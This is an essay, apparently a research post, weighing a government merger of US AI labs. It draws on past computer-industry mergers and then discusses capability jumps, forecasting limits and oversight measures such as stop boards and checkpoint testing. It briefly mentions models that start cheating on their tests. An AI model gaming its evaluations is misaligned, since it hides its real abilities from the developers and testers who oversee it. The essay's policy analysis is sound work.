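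Its debt may be even more useful. Researchers could track the gap between interest rates on the loans Broadcom supports and on the $4.5 billion it doesn't, and check whether new loan contracts let lenders withhold money if the government takes control. An extra half a percentage point would hardly slow construction, but an extra five points, or lenders withholding the money, could stop whole data centers from being built.

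Those prices would still depend on the kind of takeover that investors had in mind. A bill would give them something definite to judge if it stated how the government would compensate owners and how much computing it would buy in each of the next five years. If Congress committed $700 billion a year, the program could keep growing even if most private investors left, but with only $244 billion a year it would need many of them to stay.

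## What happened when governments merged computer makers

From the 1960s on, several governments decided that their computer companies were too small to keep up with IBM, the dominant American company, and made them merge or work together. These are the closest historical cases to a merger of AI labs, because the companies were rivals in a fast-moving industry that depended on research. The Manhattan Project had no rival companies to combine, and the Bell System was a monopoly that the government broke up. Unlike the American AI labs, however, the computer makers were far behind the industry leader.

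### Britain merges two incompatible companies

Peter Hall, who ran Ferranti's computer business and later worked for ICL, describes how the British effort began in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2005). When Harold Wilson became prime minister in October 1964, he gave his new minister of technology one month to save the British computer industry. The obvious step was to merge the two main companies, International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and the computer division of English Electric, but both refused. Each was bringing out a full range of machines, ICT's 1900 series and English Electric's System 4, and programs written for one range wouldn't run on the other.

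By 1967 English Electric was losing money on System 4, and ICT needed the government to guarantee a loan. The next minister, Tony Benn, offered help if the companies merged and threatened to have nothing more to do with the industry if they didn't. Engineers from both sides then concluded that a future range of computers could run both companies' programs. That ended the deadlock, and International Computers Limited (ICL) began work in 1968.

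The state paid little for its merger. Benn told Parliament that it would give up to £13.5 million for research over four years and buy 10.5% of the shares for £3.5 million, leaving the rest with private shareholders, according to Hansard (1968), the official record of debates. The government had earlier raised the possibility of £25–30 million. Benn insisted that this was not nationalization and that he wouldn't interfere in daily management.

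ICL was the largest specialist computer company outside the United States, but its entire revenue was smaller than IBM's research budget. ICT had held about 2% of the world market in 1964, and the merger hardly changed that. In the 1968 debate, the opposition spokesman David Price noted that Britain had only about 1,400 of the Western world's 50,000 computers. He doubted that such a small market could support a company selling so many kinds of machine, and thought ICL would need European partners.

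The new board first planned to drop the 1900 series and sell only System 4. Virgilio Pasquali, who helped to study the idea, recalls in another issue of the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* that the plan lasted a week. System 4 machines cost much more to make than the 1900s, on which ICL was already making very little profit. The company decided to keep both ranges while it designed a third to replace them. In 1969 its planners compared seven designs and chose one that combined the best features of several others.

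ICL announced the new range, the 2900 series, in October 1974, six years after the merger, and delivered the first machine that December. The smaller models came years late or not at all, and the operating system was slow and full of bugs. ICL's engineers had written software that let the new machines run old 1900 programs, but the company kept it for internal use because it wanted to sell the 2900 on its own merits. It gave in and released this software in 1977, along with a version for System 4 customers. The merger was meant to end duplication, but by then it had left ICL supporting four operating systems.

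Meanwhile customers were turning to small computers, which the new range didn't suit. One of ICL's best sellers was the 2903, a small machine that used the old 1900 instructions and that ICL developed quickly from parts it already had. ICL sold about 2,600 of these and closely related models in five years.

### Why the British merger took so long

Some of the delay had causes other than the merger. ICL lost most of 1970 to talks about sharing the new range with a French company, CII, and an American one, CDC, and kept revising its designs to suit them. Then sales fell across the industry, and in 1971 ICL laid off more than 3,000 people.

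ICL received the least government money when it needed it most. Payments fell from £4.35 million in 1968–69 to £2.25 million in 1971–72, then jumped to nearly £12 million the next year (Hansard, 1977). A new Conservative government had taken office in 1970 promising not to prop up struggling companies, and it took two years to change its mind. The state paid ICL £57 million between 1968 and 1976, counting the grant, the shares and £40 million in further research support (Hansard, 1976).

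Hall puts French support for computers at £139 million from 1966 to 1975 and German support at £365 million from 1967 to 1975. His British total of £31 million is too low, since ICL alone got almost twice that, but Britain clearly spent the least of the three.

The staff seem to have been less of a problem than the products. In *Another ICL Anthology* (Carmichael, 1998), an insider recalls that people from the different companies remained recognizable, but that their origins never stopped them from doing what was right for ICL. Loyal employees may remember their company too fondly, but this is some evidence against jhallard's fear that a forced change must demoralize a technical workforce. ICL's engineers also had a new machine to build, which probably helped morale.

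### The rescue and the sale to Fujitsu

For a while ICL looked like a success. Between 1972 and 1979 its profit rose from £3 million to £45 million and its turnover rose from £150 million to £624 million, though high inflation accounts for a good part of the rise in turnover. The state sold its shares for £24 million more than it had paid. But in January 1979 IBM launched machines that offered about four times as much performance for the money, and a recession and a strong pound soon made ICL's position worse.

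Within 18 months of selling its stake in ICL, the government had to rescue the company by guaranteeing up to £200 million of bank loans for two years. The main reason, according to Hansard (1981), was that about 20 government departments depended on ICL machines worth more than £300 million for work that included defense and tax collection. The bailout that jhallard imagines for an AI lab has a similar cause.

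ICL's new chief executive, Robb Wilmot, canceled the company's development of its own advanced chips and arranged to use chips from the Japanese company Fujitsu. "Even if we become competitive, we will only be competitive for a microsecond," he said of the British chips. The deal made ICL's large computers profitable again but left the company dependent on a foreign supplier. STC, a British telephone equipment maker, bought ICL in 1984. As *A Brief History of ICL* recounts, Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL in 1990 and the rest in 1998, and dropped the name in 2002.

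ICL did outlast some much richer competitors. General Electric gave up making computers in 1970 and RCA in 1971, and ICL remained a British company for nearly 20 years after that. But Wilson's government had wanted a company that could compete with IBM around the world, and in 1981 IBM's turnover was 15 times ICL's.

### France keeps changing partners

France had stronger reasons to want its own computers. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let the French atomic energy commission buy large American machines, which would have helped it develop a hydrogen bomb. General Electric had also bought control of Bull, the leading French computer maker. In 1966 President de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a program to create a national computer industry. The government merged two smaller makers into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), which was privately owned but relied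 on public money and public customers.

CII first made an American computer under license, then developed its own range, the Iris. It sold only about a hundred of the most powerful model, the Iris 80. French officials favored CII so strongly that, by Hall's account, ICL could hardly sell anything to the French state.

In July 1971, engineers from CII and ICL agreed on the outline of a joint range of computers. ICL had already changed how its new machines would store data to prepare for the joint range. Then the French government approved more money for the Plan Calcul, and CII withdrew. The timing suggests that the subsidy made a foreign partner seem less necessary.

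Two years later CII formed an alliance called Unidata with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands. Each company would design some of the models in a common range, and all three would sell them. Together they might have had the European scale that Price had called for. But in 1975 the French government decided to merge CII with Honeywell Bull, which was the old Bull under another American owner, since Honeywell had bought General Electric's computer business. Unidata collapsed before the partners had finished their range.

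The new company, CII-Honeywell Bull, had a French majority and much larger sales than CII, but most of those sales came from Honeywell's products and customers. It stopped making the Iris 80, and CII's customers eventually had to move to a range from the Bull side. In one decade, CII's engineers had worked on a licensed American design, their own design and two joint European ones, and the company that absorbed them had little use for that work.

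François Mitterrand's Socialist government nationalized Bull in 1982 and added other French firms' small-computer businesses to it, which brought in still more incompatible machines. Bull lost heavily, recovered in the mid-1980s and was making huge losses again by 1990. The state sold it off during the 1990s and has since bought it back. Full ownership let the government choose Bull's managers and pay its debts, but Bull still had too many product lines.

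### Japan's three pairs

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had six computer makers to deal with. In 1970 IBM launched a new range, and the United States was pressing Japan to open its market. MITI would have liked fewer and larger companies, but the makers wouldn't merge. In 1971 it grouped them into three pairs and offered to pay about half the cost of developing new machines:

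| Pair | New range | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu and Hitachi | M series | Could run programs written for IBM machines |
| NEC and Toshiba | ACOS | Drew on Honeywell and General Electric designs |
| Mitsubishi Electric and Oki | COSMO | Its own design |

All three pairs announced machines in 1974, about three years later. That was twice as fast as ICL, but they had integrated much less. Fujitsu and Hitachi divided the models between them, then designed their machines largely separately, wrote different operating systems and competed for the same customers. Toshiba and Oki later gave up large computers, so the industry became more concentrated, but mostly because the weaker companies left.

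Fujitsu was soon making chips well ahead of IBM's. From 1975 an American company, Amdahl, used them in computers that ran IBM's programs and gave at least twice the performance for the price. Amdahl's computers were very successful. Wilmot later turned to Fujitsu to save ICL.

### The VLSI Project

From 1976 to 1980, MITI had five of these companies (all but Oki) share research on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), putting tens of thousands of components or more on a single chip. The project cost about ¥70 billion, nearly $300 million at the time. The government provided roughly ¥30 billion of this as loans that the companies had to repay only if the results made money.

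About a hundred researchers from the companies and a government laboratory worked in a joint laboratory in Kawasaki. They studied problems that every chipmaker had, such as how to draw finer patterns on silicon and how to grow crystals with fewer defects. But the joint laboratory probably received no more than a fifth of the project's money. The companies spent the rest in their own laboratories, where they kept their product designs to themselves. When the project ended, the researchers went back to their employers, which competed fiercely to sell memory chips.

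By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and many people in Europe and the United States gave the VLSI Project much of the credit. Historians still disagree about how much it deserved. Its admirers say it led to better silicon and encouraged Nikon and Canon to build chipmaking machines. Skeptics reply that the companies were already investing heavily, that the national telephone company had its own chip program, and that most of the work took place in the companies' laboratories. Drawing circuits with electron beams, one of the joint laboratory's main research areas, never became the usual way to mass-produce chips.

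The skeptics probably have the stronger argument about how much the project mattered. Japan's companies would have become formidable without it, though perhaps a little later.

MITI tried something similar in 1982 with the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers for AI based on formal logic, again with company researchers in a joint laboratory. It produced some respected research but no commercial success, partly because ordinary computers improved so quickly. The VLSI researchers had worked on problems that the companies needed to solve whatever they sold, whereas in the Fifth Generation project MITI bet on one kind of computer.

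### Sematech and the missing $300 million

Japan's success alarmed American chipmakers. Fourteen of them formed a research consortium, Sematech, in 1987, with $100 million a year from the federal government and about as much from its members. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together but were reluctant to show rivals their best ones. Sematech soon concentrated on helping the companies that supplied all of them with chipmaking equipment.

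Economists wanted to know whether Sematech increased research or only saved its members money. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe how it could do either. A company may avoid research that would help its rivals as much as itself. If a consortium committed all its members to paying for such research, their research spending should rise. But if the companies had been doing the same research separately, sharing it would let them spend less.

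Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other American chipmakers, using company accounts from 1971 to 1993. They found that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the companies had good reason to pay for Sematech themselves, and the subsidy is hard to justify. But the National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* calls the effect small and only marginally statistically significant. Spending figures also don't show what kind of research the members cut, so they may have dropped some useful work along with the duplication.

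For AI labs, this is modest evidence that rivals repeat enough of one another's research for sharing to save money.

Competition among Sematech's members seems to have survived, and a speaker at a National Academies meeting said that Sematech had done its work without weakening it. American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s, but Sematech was only one possible reason. Intel's processors were also selling extremely well, a trade agreement restrained Japanese exporters, and South Korean companies were taking the memory market from Japan.

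### Did shared research work and mergers fail?

| Case | Did scale rise? | How long did integration take? | Did products stay incompatible? | Did rivalry survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Yes, but it stayed far smaller than IBM | 6 years to the first common machine | Yes, for over a decade | Only with foreign companies |
| CII and Bull | Yes, mainly through Honeywell | Many years, with several fresh starts | Yes | Mostly with foreign companies |
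| Unidata | Briefly | Never finished | Yes | Yes, after it collapsed |
| Japan's pairs | Only a little | 3 years to new machines | Yes, even within a pair | Yes |
| VLSI Project | For part of the research | Less than 4 years | Didn't matter | Yes |
| Sematech | For part of the research | A few years to settle on a role | Didn't matter | Yes |

These cases give some support to the idea that governments should encourage companies to share research and never force them to merge, but less than they seem to.

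Cooperation without a merger often failed too. Unidata and ICL's planned joint range with CII both left the companies independent, and neither produced a complete range. In 1984 ICL, Bull and Siemens set up a joint research center in Munich. David Talbot, a former ICL manager, told the Computer Conservation Society that the center was essentially a political statement and that Siemens took care to keep it small. In the more successful projects, companies shared techniques that each could use in its own products. The projects that failed usually required companies to agree on a common product, whether or not they had merged.

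The Japanese companies also had advantages unrelated to how MITI organized them. They had a large, protected home market, and most belonged to groups that also sold products such as telephone exchanges and power stations, so they could survive bad years in computers. ICL had no other business to support it. Fujitsu and Hitachi could also sell to IBM's customers because their machines ran IBM's programs, while ICL chose a design that didn't. The ICL merger might have worked if the company had built on System 4, which was largely IBM-compatible.

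Governments also tend to merge companies that are already in trouble. English Electric wanted to get out of computers, and the companies that formed CII were small and weak. These businesses would probably have done badly even without a merger.

Germany is a rough comparison, since it spent about six times as much as Britain gave ICL and kept several computer makers. Hall doubts that the Germans or the French did any better than the British. Despite each government's efforts, IBM's share of the European market was about the same at the end of the period as at the beginning.

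### What carries over to AI

A merged American AI program would start in a much stronger position than any of these companies. ICL was still far smaller than its dominant rival after its merger, whereas the AI program would have about three and a half times the compute of the largest lab in the world. It also wouldn't need to win customers from a dominant rival, and if taxpayers funded it, it might not need customers at all. The European companies failed mainly at selling computers, so their record is weak evidence of whether a merged program could train a larger model.

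Incompatibility should also be easier to deal with. ICL couldn't abandon its old computer ranges because customers had spent years writing software for them. Businesses can usually switch AI models with much less trouble, and a state program could retire four labs' models if it had to. The labs' chips and training code would still differ, but engineers could work on that without asking any customer to change.

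ICL's choice of design is a better warning. The company had two ranges of computers, each with its own supporters, and decided to design a third from the best ideas available. Pasquali, who led the design team, remembers the work as extraordinary and very exciting. The result was elegant, but it arrived six years later. The managers of a merged AI program would be tempted to combine five labs' methods in the same way. They would probably get a large run sooner by taking one lab's whole system, even if some of its parts were worse than a rival's, and adding the other labs' methods in later runs.

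A very rough conversion suggests how long a delay the other choice could cause. ICL took about six years to deliver its first common machine, or one and a half generations of IBM's processors, which lasted about four years each in the 1970s. If a generation of frontier models lasts about a year, the same delay would be 18 months, compared with the 11 months or so that merging the labs' chips might save. Money troubles and talks with foreign companies caused much of ICL's delay, and a well-funded program could avoid those. But even half the delay, nine months, would use up most of the gain.

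Governments were also unreliable partners. Britain promised help in 1968, became reluctant in 1970, paid generously from 1972, sold its shares in 1979 and rescued the company in 1981. These shifts usually followed an election or a crisis. France abandoned Unidata after two years. An AI program that planned one very large run might finish before government policy changed, but a program meant to stay ahead for five years would have to last through at least one presidential election.

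## Sudden jumps in capability and less warning

If a merged program avoids such delays and the extra chips work as hoped, its first large model may differ from the last one by more than people are used to. OpenAI's own plans could make the training run after GPT-6 Astra about four times as large as Astra's. If a merger multiplied that by 3.5, the run would be about 14 times as large as Astra's. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules called for new tests at each doubling, and this increase would span nearly four doublings before counting any improvement in methods.

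Developers learn a lot from training models of intermediate size. When they notice that one model has started to cheat on its tests, or can write a working attack on a web browser, they know to look for a stronger version of the same thing in the next size up. Outsiders learn this way too, because rival labs release models of different sizes at different times. If nobody trains the intermediate models, all these changes appear at once in the next large model.

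A jump in compute doesn't always surprise people. GPT-4.5 used far more compute than GPT-4 and still disappointed people. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1 in the two years between them, so users had already seen much of the improvement.

### What developers can forecast

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to small models and use to forecast larger ones. What they forecast best is training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The most widely used version is

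loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ,

where *p* is the number of parameters and *d* the number of tokens in the training data. No model can get below ε, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. Compute is proportional to *p* × *d*. If a lab balances the two well, the loss above ε shrinks in proportion to compute^(−ικ/(ι+κ)). With ι and κ both at 0.3, which is roughly right for language models, the exponent is −0.15, and a run 14 times as large removes about a third of the loss above ε.

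Even this forecast requires careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They got an accurate law only after trying 256 combinations of training settings. With 16 combinations they couldn't estimate it reliably, and with four they saw no law at all. They also warn that small errors compound as researchers extrapolate further. A merged program that built a new recipe from several labs' methods would have to do much of this tuning again.

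Developers who know a model's loss often can't predict what it will be able to do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, provided they learned from the same data. A model trained on five labs' pooled private data would have learned from different data than earlier models, so developers couldn't infer its abilities from those of an earlier model with the same loss.

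Forecasts of single abilities are much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably on only 18. On the others, it fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The last pattern is the worrying one for a program that skips model sizes, because results from smaller models give no warning of the sharp rise. Some of the irregularity may come from how researchers set up their tests, since one task with an erratic pattern in that study showed a clean trend in another.

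*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance averaged over many tasks follows a smooth curve, even though performance on individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse. The paper also describes a neural network trained to forecast performance on individual tasks. It did 44% better than a standard formula across 66 tasks, so this kind of forecasting may improve.

The best evidence that capabilities improve smoothly with compute comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used scores from several thousand models to estimate the score that only 2% of models beat at each amount of pre-training compute. On all six benchmarks, this near-best score rose along an S-shaped curve as compute grew. On four of them, a curve fitted to older models fit newer ones almost as well. In mathematics, newer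 models kept scoring above the curve at the same compute, which suggests that better training methods were raising the limit.

This is only partly reassuring, because Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only at amounts of compute that earlier models had used, and a merged program's first run would be far outside that range. A smooth curve can also be steep. In the middle of an S-curve, a 14-fold increase in compute could take a model from failing most of a test to passing most of it, without any break in the trend.

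### The jump that needed no merger

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a sudden jump in capability from a single lab. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

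The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

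Seven months is slightly more than the five or six months of overall progress that merging the labs' chips would probably add. Abilities don't all improve at the same rate, so a merger that brought the average forward by six months might bring some dangerous ability forward by a year.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was on trend after accounting for its larger size, and that the break from the past was labs' ability to increase model size again. If he is right, the jump came largely from greater scale, which a merger would also provide.

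Mythos also shows how easily testers can miss a jump. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up. AISI then received a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had finished before. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5, so someone who tested only that version would have missed most of the jump.

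Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. A model several doublings further on would get the same score, so testers couldn't use those tasks to tell how much stronger it was.

### Who would notice?

People outside Anthropic found out about Mythos Preview because the company announced it, gave AISI access and let selected organizations use it to repair their software. AISI shares what it learns with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. In December 2026 the center published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A secret national program could prevent such warnings by telling nobody outside the government what its model can do.

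A merger would also remove the rivals whose models serve as a warning. GPT-5.5 was ahead of trend too, so defenders could see that the improvement wasn't limited to one company. As Forethought points out, a single project would also leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. But releases are already becoming a less complete guide to what labs can build, since Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

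Large data centers are much harder to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images and permits to estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Outsiders can therefore estimate the capacity of an American site too. The biggest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to running chips, which gives outsiders a long warning.

Pooling the labs' compute would start with data centers that already exist. From above, a data center serving customers looks much like one training a model. Observers might spot new power plants or new cables between sites. If the program took chips away from customers, their complaints would probably be the first public sign of a larger training run.

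### Training in steps

A program without domestic rivals could choose to be more careful than the labs are. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it could set one list of danger signs that require a pause, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Anthropic's policy, as she described it in 2025, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if such a company overtook it.

She proposes that a board of technical experts approve each model by a supermajority before and after pre-training, before staff use it for research, and whenever it gets access to more systems. Each time, the developers would have to argue, with evidence, that continuing is safe. Any member of the technical staff could stop a run immediately, but increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it stopped. She doubts that developers can yet make a full safety argument for much more advanced models, so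 she expects pauses to be necessary.

A very large run also reaches every smaller compute total first. Suppose the 14-fold run takes 100 days. It would reach Astra's total compute after about a week, twice that after two weeks, four times after four and eight times after eight. The program could save a checkpoint at each of these points and test it.

However, a half-trained model can look weaker than it is. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and when Lourie and colleagues did this with their small models, the error in their forecast fell by 98%. Post-training then improves the model further. For a fair test, the program would have to copy each checkpoint, finish the copy's training by lowering the learning rate, and post-train it. If the main run stopped for two weeks at each of the four points, the model would be eight weeks late, which would use up about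 a third of the five or six months that pooling might gain.

### Waiting before the next model

The program could also use its lead to pause after finishing a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. At the end of November he proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without people understanding what is happening.

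Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, treated the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure to keep up. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

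Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time such waits would buy, assuming they start in January 2027 and cover every improvement to a model:

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
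| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

By contrast, he estimates that the six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Research continues during such a delay, which makes up for most of the lost time.

These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Taken at face value, they suggest that a merged program with a lead of five or six months could wait the 60–90 days and still automate AI research three or four months before the leading lab would have without a merger or a wait. The wait would have used up most of that lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work, and that loss may be hard to defend to a government that merged the labs to go faster.

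### Why a program built to win might not stop

Hadshar and Davidson warn that the reason for creating a single project could make it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even if the project had a longer lead. Hastings-Woodhouse sees the same danger when test results are inconclusive, as they often will be, because leaders who fear an adversary may accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb.

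AI labs already argue against stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, the few months that pooling adds to that lead wouldn't be enough without an agreement.

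China might respond by merging its own labs, as in AI 2027, or by trying harder and earlier to steal the program's models. Either could shorten the program's lead, and a successful theft would eliminate the time set aside for a pause. Even a real pause might not reassure anyone, because satellites can't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the program to develop ways to verify a pause, perhaps with controls built into the chips. The hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed with China in September is useful in an emergency, but neither side can use it to see what the other is training.

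### Rules to write before the merger

A limit on how much larger each training run can be is the simplest thing to set in advance. A rule that no run may be more than four times the size of the last fully tested one would split the 14-fold jump into two steps. The smaller run would take only about 25 to 30 days on the same chips. Testing it would take longer, but developers and outsiders could study a finished model before the largest one existed.

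The power to stop matters more and is harder to arrange. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give the board legal authority to refuse a new run. Without that authority, the people who promised to win the race would decide whether the test results were bad enough to justify a delay. The board would also need members whom the program's leaders can't dismiss for refusing a run.

Outside testers such as AISI could restore some of the lost warning if they had access to more than one checkpoint during training and the right to alert companies that run hospitals, banks and power grids. They could alert these companies without publishing how the model works, but they would need to have harder tests ready before the run begins.
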